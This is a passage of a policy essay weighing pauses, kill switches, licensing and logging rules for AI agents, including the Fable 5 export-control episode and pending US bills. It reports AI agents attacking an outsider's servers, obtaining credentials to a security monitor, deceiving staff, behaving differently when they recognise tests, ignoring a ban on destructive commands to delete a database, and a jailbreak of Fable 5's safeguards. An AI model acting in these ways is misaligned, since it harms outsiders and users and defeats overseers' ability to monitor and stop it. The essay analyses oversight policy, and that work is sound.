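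It may even be a reason to keep them in use, because researchers would otherwise lose the evidence from accidents like PocketOS's. A supporter of a halt could answer that volunteers in controlled trials would supply much of the same evidence, and that companies don't disclose many of their failures anyway. Both points are fair, but agents also help with safety research. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz used to think that slowing down was pointless, and reconsidered after seeing how much agents had sped up the best safety researchers. A halt that covered those researchers' agents would slow their work and so waste some of the time it gained.

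Companies also might not use a pause to work on safeguards. If the pause covered only deployment, they could keep training, and the agents they released afterward would be stronger than any the public had dealt with before. Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly address this, since they would see what a company was doing during the pause.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). An agent working inside a company is already deployed, so this is a pause in deployment. It is well aimed, because a fault in an agent that helps build models could affect every later model. But two weeks is short. At OpenAI, about two weeks passed between the first unauthorised message and anyone noticing the problem, and the full investigation began nearly two months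 later.

### Competition with China

Opponents of a pause most often object that China would not stop. White reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that handles AI bills, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow. Anang Mittal adds in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* that Beijing could sign an agreement and then exempt military research or dispute American measurements. Mittal puts the gap between the two countries' models at months, not years.

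Companies face the same difficulty, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Both sides in the dilemma would be better off holding back together, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead. Outside enforcement can change the result, which is why the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories appealed to a government instead of promising to slow down themselves.

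This is why Amodei would support a pause only if it were global and verifiable, with China taking part. In December he wrote that US companies should not stop alone. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" and added "but we should try", according to Reuters. Without such a pause, Newsweek reports, he wants democracies to slow down under strong regulation while holding China back through chip export controls, better security at AI companies and a crackdown on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs.

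Only weeks earlier, Amodei (2026) had called pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. China's participation would address only the first, so this statement is hard to reconcile with the later one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about the third more than he argues for it.

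China has shown little enthusiasm so far. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that its foreign ministry responded to the September essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The reaction isn't surprising, because the essay combined a request for China's cooperation with measures meant to cripple its industry. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the essay called for Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on its remote access to data centres abroad.

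On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China would join a verifiable pause. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor refused. She said that China had noted the remarks and supports work on AI safety through the United Nations and similar bodies, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026). The White House has at least taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

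The US might be able to slow down without waiting for China. The newsletter article *America First*, from mtslive, raises this possibility, starting from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. If Mittal is right about the gap between the two countries, the US could slow down for a few months before China caught up, much less than the year or two Amodei wants.

Mittal also argues that arms control is a poor model for a pause, because inspectors can count warheads but can't keep track of software. They can count data centres, though, and Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the US and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Such a limit would delay future models but leave today's agents running.

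Competition with China is a weaker objection to halting deployment alone than to halting training too, since American companies could keep training better models. But they would still lose ground in adoption and global distribution. In May 2026, Anthropic described a lead over China as including both of these, as well as the intelligence of the models.

### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are a harder problem for a deployment halt. According to Mittal, developers based about seven in ten of this year's new open models on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and US companies are already modifying such models for their own products. Mittal predicts that under a pause, Americans would use as much AI as before, but more of it would be made in China.

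A government could respond by banning a class of agents, whatever their origin. Banks and power companies, where a failing agent could do great damage, would obey the ban, but criminals would not. The NCSC found that many criminals already run open-weight models.

If a model has dangerous skills, a halt has to come before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can reverse that form of deployment. A government that waited for the first serious incident would be too late. This makes the second premise much easier to defend for published weights than for an agent that a company can switch off.

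A halt would also take tools away from defenders. Mittal writes that researchers at Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because Claude models refused to examine the data. Lawmakers could exempt security work, but the exemption would be hard to write. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable model went offline under pressure from the Trump administration, which said it could return once the company had fixed a "jailbreak", a way round its safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, objected that the company could not do so without broadly removing Fable's ability to write code, since attack and defence use the same skill. The episode shows that a government can halt a single commercial model, at least for a week. The fourth premise is therefore much more likely to hold for one company's product than for agents in general.

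A halt to development would be easier on defenders, who could keep their current tools while attackers waited longer for better ones, at least from countries that took part.

### Whether lighter measures would do

People who want AI to slow down disagree about the fifth premise. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws call coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, so they presumably don't think their own laws are enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. If legislators are that slow, rules may well arrive too late, but the same legislators would also have to pass a pause.

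Most of Amodei's proposals stop short of a halt. His November outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing. His June proposal is closer to a halt on deployment. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as a system in which outside assessors would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a model's deployment if the assessors found an unacceptable risk. The risks covered would be cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

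This kind of pause would halt one model on evidence about that model, and the idea has had support for some time. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the GPT-4 era, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The experts could agree on that statement and still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough, so the figure shows less consensus than it seems to. The question was also about pausing development rather than deployment.

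The fifth premise is false for ordinary agents. A delay on deletions would have protected PocketOS's database, and software that enforced approval would have protected Yue's email. The premise is more plausible for agents that can hack their way past their permissions and run in large numbers on systems people depend on. The first two premises hold for those agents too, so it makes sense to keep them out of use until someone has shown that their limits work. Mittal, who opposes Sanders's pause, would also accept guardrails for autonomous systems with internet access.

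The third premise mainly supports a halt to development, because the extra time is most useful before anyone trains a stronger model. Someone who mainly fears a botnet built by a company's own agents should ask for limits on training and on companies' internal use of their models, but need not oppose deploying the refund agent.

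## What a pause would cover and how it would end

A law that kept the most dangerous agents out of use until the limits on them worked would have to specify which agents it covers, what triggers the pause, who orders it, how inspectors check compliance, and what ends it. If the definition is too broad, the law would also stop harmless agents, and if the trigger comes too late, dangerous agents will already have done damage. The official who orders the pause may be biased or lack clear legal authority. Some agents run where inspectors can't see them. Without a condition for ending it, the pause would amount to an indefinite ban.

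### The Cruise precedent

California settled all five in October 2023, when it stopped Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, from running driverless taxis. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it had concluded that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said that Cruise had not at first shown it footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this.

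The suspension covered only Cruise's driverless cars, and the company could still test with a human at the wheel. The department had issued the permits, so it needed no new law to suspend them. Compliance was easy to check, because an empty driver's seat is visible from the street. The suspension had no set end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department that its cars were safe before it could get the permits back. Waymo, its main competitor, kept carrying passengers in the same city.

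The halt was well aimed because it removed the company that had lost the regulator's trust without removing the technology. It also hurt Cruise, since General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the permits it had lost.

AI agents fit this model less well. No agency issues permits for them, so there is nothing to suspend. The same fault is also more likely to appear at several companies. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all attacked outsiders during tests in 2026, and a halt aimed only at OpenAI would not have covered the other two.

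### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

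A system counts as advanced if its training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters times the tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later, uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. A pause set at 10^25 would therefore have covered Llama 3.1 but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek reported that its model matched or beat Llama on most tests.

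Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary could move the threshold as the technology changed. That would keep the definition current, but the reach of a law with prison sentences would then depend on one official.

The ban has a more serious definition problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. In press accounts of the bill as introduced, such as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the system has to exceed human ability. A system that only equals an ordinary office worker might fall under the first wording but not the second. It also matters whether the system is compared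 with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field. Because the ban has no provision for ending it, a mistake in the definition would be much harder to undo than a badly placed threshold.

It is also unclear how the proposal would treat "precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems that display them, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A ban could cover agents already in use, since OpenAI's internal coding agents have tried to deceive staff. The sponsors probably intend something narrower, because in their summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

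The pause begins when the law passes. The main attraction of this design is that no disaster has to happen first.

Wilkins reports that the department would get complete access to AI companies' digital and physical infrastructure to check compliance. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Inspection is a plausible way to police training, which at this scale needs large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes extending the idea abroad through a coalition, led by the US and China, that would track AI chips and verify their use. Current, safe applications would remain available. But chip tracking is poorly suited to enforcing a halt on deployment,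 since an agent can do a lot of harm from one rented server.

The exit condition could make the pause last too long or end too soon. To be "fully staffed", a cabinet department needs money from Congress and Senate confirmation for its top posts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had no Senate-confirmed director for its first two years because opponents of the agency blocked the appointment. An opponent of AI could prolong the pause by blocking nominees, while a president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules. Neither half of the condition requires anyone to show that AI has become safer. Developers would have to show that afterwards, when they submit plans and seek approval to deploy.

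The bill, H.R. 10538, has not passed either chamber. It gained support among Democrats after they won Congress in November, and Wilkins quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari asking for a pause and a ban to come on the new majority's first day. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

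### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. It wouldn't stop any systems immediately. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to take these steps after an incident. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent.

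The Kill Switch Act covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Meta reported about 31 million processor-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which comes to about $77 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour. That model would count as advanced under the Sanders and Casar bill but would not be covered by the Kill Switch Act. The revenue test is harder to defend, because it would exempt a laboratory with a very powerful model and no customers. The Secretary would have to revise both definitions within 90 days and then every year, so this gap might not last.

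Most descriptions of the trigger focus on its highest threshold, which is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. None of the accidents at Replit, PocketOS or Amazon came near that. But three other kinds of event also count, and none requires any damage:

- sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down;
- concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
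- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The third, loss of control, is defined very broadly. Its examples include disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context" and altering safety restrictions without authority. PocketOS's agent ignored a ban on destructive commands, so the Secretary could arguably have shut down the model it ran on, Claude Opus 4.6. The phrase "developer or operator" may widen the definition further, because on a literal reading it covers an agent that follows a criminal operator's instructions against its developer's wishes.

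The Act also requires any action to be proportionate, and it lists milder options such as suspending one account or one pattern of use. A sensible Secretary would have responded to PocketOS, if at all, by suspending a pattern of use. The definition gives very little protection against overreaction, so that protection comes mainly from the requirement to be proportionate.

All four triggers exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, and the text specifies a controlled environment. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exemption stopped applying when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI didn't control. But the text doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could answer that the whole episode was a structured test. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging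 Face disclosed the breach, so the drafters probably didn't have that case in mind. The exemption is reasonable for bad behaviour that stays inside a test, but it should end when an agent touches an outsider's system.

Even without the exemption, an order could have come too late. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and OpenAI's agents did their damage at Hugging Face within days. The Secretary would also have to know which company to order, and for days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, nobody outside OpenAI could have named the right one.

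Once an order arrived, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify this by audit, on-site inspection or other means. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

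The Act sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for lifting one. The appeals concern whether the Secretary should have issued the order. A company that needed four months to repair a fault would by then have missed both deadlines, and would depend on the Secretary's goodwill to resume. This is the Act's worst omission, but it would be easy to correct by requiring the Secretary to state in each order what repair would end it.

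The Act was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, according to its official record. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill-tracking page, listed it as in committee in late August. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Halts that happened in 2026

Employers and governments have stopped some uses of agents without any such law. In early 2026 Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-run companies to keep OpenClaw off office computers. Some private companies, including Meta, told staff not to use it on work machines. These bans restricted where people could use OpenClaw, which suits an open-source program that no one can recall. An employer can also see what its own computers are running. But the bans did not protect people who gave OpenClaw access to their private email at home, who had nobody else to check their settings.

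Anthropic's halt after the summer's incidents covered the outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. The company's new rules for testers closely fit what had gone wrong. But Anthropic itself decided what triggered the halt, what it covered and how it would end. And if training continues while testing is stopped, the company knows less about its newest models for as long as the halt lasts.

The government's action against Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 shows what can go wrong when nobody has decided beforehand who may order a halt. The Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to restrict what leaves the country. LawAI, a legal research group, accepts that the decision may have been wise but objects that the government was caught by surprise, relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. The Kill Switch Act would improve on this,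 though the first appeal would go to the same Secretary who gave the order.

### Four agents under the two bills

The table shows how the two bills would affect particular agents. It assumes that the commercial agents run on a leading American model released before either bill took effect, and that the Sanders and Casar ban does not cover that model.

| Agent | Sanders and Casar bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
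|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Keeps running during the pause | Keeps running unless its model is shut down |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | Keeps running during the pause | Keeps running, but its conduct could trigger an order |
| Self-hosted agent on an open-weight model | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Unreleased frontier agent | Further development stops at once | Keeps running, unless an incident outside testing leads to an order |

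The shopping agent would stay available during the pause but might not after it ends. The developer of its model would then need a charter, and a retailer that offers the agent might count as selling advanced AI and need one too. Under the Kill Switch Act, the retailer is probably too small to be covered. Its agent could still stop working because of something another customer's agent did, since both depend on the same model. However, the Act directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to switch users to an earlier version.

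The Sanders and Casar bill treats the coding agent and the shopping agent alike, although the coding agent can delete a company's records in seconds. Both bills start from how much computing power went into the model, which is the same whether the agent can buy lamps or wipe a database. A law would have to refer to an agent's permissions to distinguish the two. It might, for instance, cover any agent that can change a live system without approval and in ways nobody can undo.

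Neither bill would do much to control self-hosted agents. The Kill Switch Act exempts personal and non-commercial use. Even when a business runs the agent, a shutdown order works only if someone can carry it out, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. The Sanders and Casar bill could stop American companies from training new open-weight models, but existing ones would remain in circulation.

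The unreleased agent is the only one the pause would clearly affect. Even then, it is unclear whether a company could keep using an already trained agent internally. Roll Call describes approval before "public deployment", and an agent that writes code for its own developer isn't publicly deployed. The Kill Switch Act might apply to that agent if it deceived its overseers during ordinary work and the developer already earned enough from its technology to be covered.

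Supporters of either bill can fairly reply that it was never meant to stop shopping agents. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) mentions "agentic" systems, but the bill's stated aim is to prevent catastrophic harm. The mismatch is a problem mainly for people who cite deleted databases as a reason to pass the bills.

### Conditions for lifting a pause

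The simplest way to end a pause is to set the end date in advance. A 2023 open letter called for developers to pause training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. A fixed-term pause can't become a permanent ban because nobody lifts it, but it can expire before any problems are fixed, and companies can wait it out without changing anything.

Other proposals would end a pause only when there is enough agreement. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a separate bill from March, quotes a call for a ban on superintelligence that would last until there was public support and a scientific consensus on safety. That standard is reasonable for a technology that might be uncontrollable, but for a class of ordinary agents it would be close to a permanent ban, because experts disagree about them and nobody has specified how much agreement would be enough.

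The moratorium bill would halt new data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The halt would therefore continue if Congress failed to pass such a law, and Congress has passed very little AI legislation so far.

A condition tied to a specific repair, like Cruise's, is usually better if the repair is possible. The administration's condition for Fable's return was poor if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic couldn't meet it without crippling the model's coding. A better condition would be one an outsider can measure, such as that a stop command halts every running copy of an agent within a minute, including copies in the middle of a task.

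Some conditions are hard to test reliably, because a model may behave differently once it recognises a simulation, as Anthropic's newer models did. Passing or failing a test is then uncertain evidence of how the model will behave in real use. A test of the stop command is more reliable, as long as the command works from outside the model and without its cooperation.

The terms of a pause also have to specify what happens if the regulator never rules on the result. Under the Kill Switch Act, failure to rule counts as refusal. That default is sensible for an agent that could break into a power grid but bad for a shopping agent, which could pass every test and still remain paused because an understaffed office hadn't started its review.

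## Rules that agents must meet before and during use

A licensing office can also block an agent by failing to rule on it. Most ex ante rules are milder and let a company use an agent immediately if it meets certain conditions, such as keeping a log or registering the agent. The main types of rule differ in what a company must hand over and who reviews it.

| Type of rule | What the company submits | Who checks | What follows |
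|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The model or agent, often with test results | A government agency | Permission to release, or refusal |
| Operating standards | Usually nothing, though it keeps an inventory and logs | The company, or a customer that insists on the standard | Repairs, or a lost contract |
| Registration with duties to the user | The agent's registration, and a certificate if it wants one | Private certifiers and a consumer agency | Legal action if the agent works against its user |
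| Risk-tiered law | More documents the more sensitive the use | Mostly the company, then national authorities | Access to the market, and fines for breaches |

### Licensing an agent

Under a licensing scheme, a company submits its agent to a regulator, which tests it or reviews other people's test results. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, called for an "FDA for AI" that would license the most advanced models. The administration then backed away from the idea, according to *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an article by Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer in Out of Control.

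Unlike a drug, which stays the same after its trial, an agent changes whenever someone gives it a new tool. The regulator therefore has to decide whether to license only the model or also its tools and permissions. Licensing only the model would treat an agent that can read an inbox the same way as one that can spend its owner's savings. But if the licence also covers tools and permissions, the company might need a new one each time it connects the agent to another program.

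Regulating agency itself, as Boddy and Joseph suggest, would be one way around this. A regulator could set a limit on independence and persistence for each kind of work, and a company could freely add tools as long as its agent stayed below it. But this depends on a measurement that they proposed only as a hypothesis. For now, an agent's permissions are a better basis for a licence because an inspector can read them.

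*White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory vetting would do little for security and a lot of harm to innovation and competition. The harm to competition is easy to believe, because a small company is more likely than a large one to run out of money while waiting for approval. The claim about security is probably right for shopping agents, but it is less convincing for a model that is very good at hacking, because even a few weeks' review could let defenders fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

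### The review under Executive Order 14409

Those few weeks are roughly what President Trump's Executive Order 14409 tries to provide. He signed it on 2 June 2026, and the text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary review within 60 days, which works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
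2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come earlier than the public release that press accounts often count from. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, and it doesn't specify what happens if the government dislikes what it finds.

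The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". It adds that the review could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the time was too short.

The White House finalised the details of its AI model evaluation framework in August but didn't publish them. On 4 August it went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". By 10 September the White House still hadn't published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing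 AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition from the left and the right wanted it made public, and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview, Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Companies that have read the rules do have an advantage, because they can design their next models to satisfy them.

The White House's AI vetting framework exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This spares small developers some trouble, but an early check matters most for open models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

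The review is also limited for agents because its benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not what an agent built on it would do with a customer's tools. The review would probably not have covered the OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because access begins shortly before a planned release.

### What the government did to Fable 5

Trump signed an order that did not authorise licensing, and ten days later his Commerce Department required one company to get a licence. Much of the argument over an "FDA for AI" is now about this episode.

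On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, via News Times, 2026). The restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter didn't order a shutdown, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

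According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick named the users he feared but apparently didn't say what was wrong with the model.

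The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious the workaround was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique only got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded.

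Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company was judging its own product. Anthropic also says the government's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department had acted against safeguards that its own experts rated highly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the action rested on the government's evaluation of the risk. He also said the action had needed no review by other agencies, S&P Global (2026) reports.

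On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding, though this drawback is smaller than Mowshowitz had feared.

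The order's legal basis is doubtful. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users see only the model's answers, not its parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat access as a release. The department could object that a foreign company can train a copy from enough answers, but the essay points out that the rules exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar case against the order.

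### Worse than an FDA

Chilson and Thierer had opposed an "FDA for AI", but they think the action against Anthropic was worse. In *Out of Control*, they compare the action to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explaining why. They expect companies to delay new models if the government can withdraw one at any time for reasons it doesn't publish.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. He considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but at least the FDA must base its decisions on technical grounds linked to specific risks, and Congress can oversee it. The public had little information in June. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* complained that there was no text to analyse, and outsiders could not read Lutnick's letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

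The government can fairly say that it had to act quickly, but speed doesn't explain why its reasons stayed secret for days afterwards. The executive order is voluntary as written, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A company that hears this will not regard the review as optional. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 also went through a government review before its release, said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

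Nearly everyone involved wants Congress to write the rules. Chilson and Thierer ask for a statute with clear standards, run by civilians. Anthropic wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) reports that the company had proposed, two days before the letter, that government should be able to block such deployments. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the review to become mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). They disagree about how many models should need permission. Whichever side prevails, a published threshold, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and an appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker would answer most of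 the complaints about what happened in June.

The government could publish what its benchmark covers and the score agents must reach while keeping the questions secret, as examiners do.

Congress has been slow to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before the election, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

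### What a test before release can predict

Even a fair licensing process would depend on tests, which may not predict how an agent behaves once people are using it. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US and British governments and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. The government learned of a bypass within three days of release. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July after the government had worked closely with OpenAI on it, and in the same week agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had lowered the agents' safeguards, so this wasn't exactly a failure of the review, but testing a model's hacking ability would not have revealed how readily it would attack the wrong target.

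If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails seriously less than about once in 1,000 runs. A company that runs it 100,000 times a day could therefore still have up to about 100 serious failures daily. The number could be higher if the tests don't resemble real use or if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Supporters of approval can reasonably reply that a test can catch a bad agent even if it can't prove that another is safe, and that drug regulators also keep monitoring medicines after approving them. More usefully, a regulator can test the controls around the agent, which, like an external stop command, don't depend on the model following instructions. Before licensing an agent that can change a live database, the regulator could require proof that the host's server refuses unapproved deletions, and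 could obtain that proof in an afternoon.

### Inventories and logs

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, relies on such controls and requires no permission. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the act aims to set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards.

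A company following the standards would first keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of its agents. Gottheimer told Sabin that nobody can currently see the agents on their networks "or verify who built them". The attack on Cline, for example, put OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. An inventory would help in such a case only if software compiled it by scanning the network, because staff filling in a form would not have known to list OpenClaw.

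The company would also keep tamper-proof logs of what its agents did. One common method gives each entry a code calculated from its contents and the code before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to alter every later code as well, and a copy of the latest code on a separate machine will reveal the change. The separate machine is important because a log that agents can reach is not much protection. OpenAI's agents, for example, got hold of credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

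Finally, the company would continuously verify its agents' actions. This could be the most or least valuable part, depending on whether the check happens before or after the action. At PocketOS, an inventory would have listed the coding agent and a log would have recorded the deletion, but the agent would still have deleted the database in nine seconds. Only a check beforehand could have prevented that, and NIST would have to decide whether to ask for one.

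The main weakness is that most organisations could ignore the standards. The bill would apply them to federal civilian agencies and push contractors bidding for new federal work to meet them. Companies that want government contracts would have a strong incentive to comply, but a small firm that makes booking software would have none. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security and may expect to gain customers. Their interest is a reason to ask whether a company could meet the standards with free tools, though it doesn't make the standards bad.

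Mandatory rules would burden small companies most if compliance cost every company the same amount. At £20,000 a year, a company with revenue of £200,000 would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of £1 billion would spend 0.002%. A legislature could reduce this burden by exempting agents that can't change anything important, or by placing the duty on the few companies that supply agents and hosting to everyone else. Railway added its 48-hour delay once, and every customer got it without doing any paperwork. A small company that built its own agent from open-source parts would still have to pay for compliance, which seems fair if the agent can delete other people's records.

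### Registration and loyalty to the user

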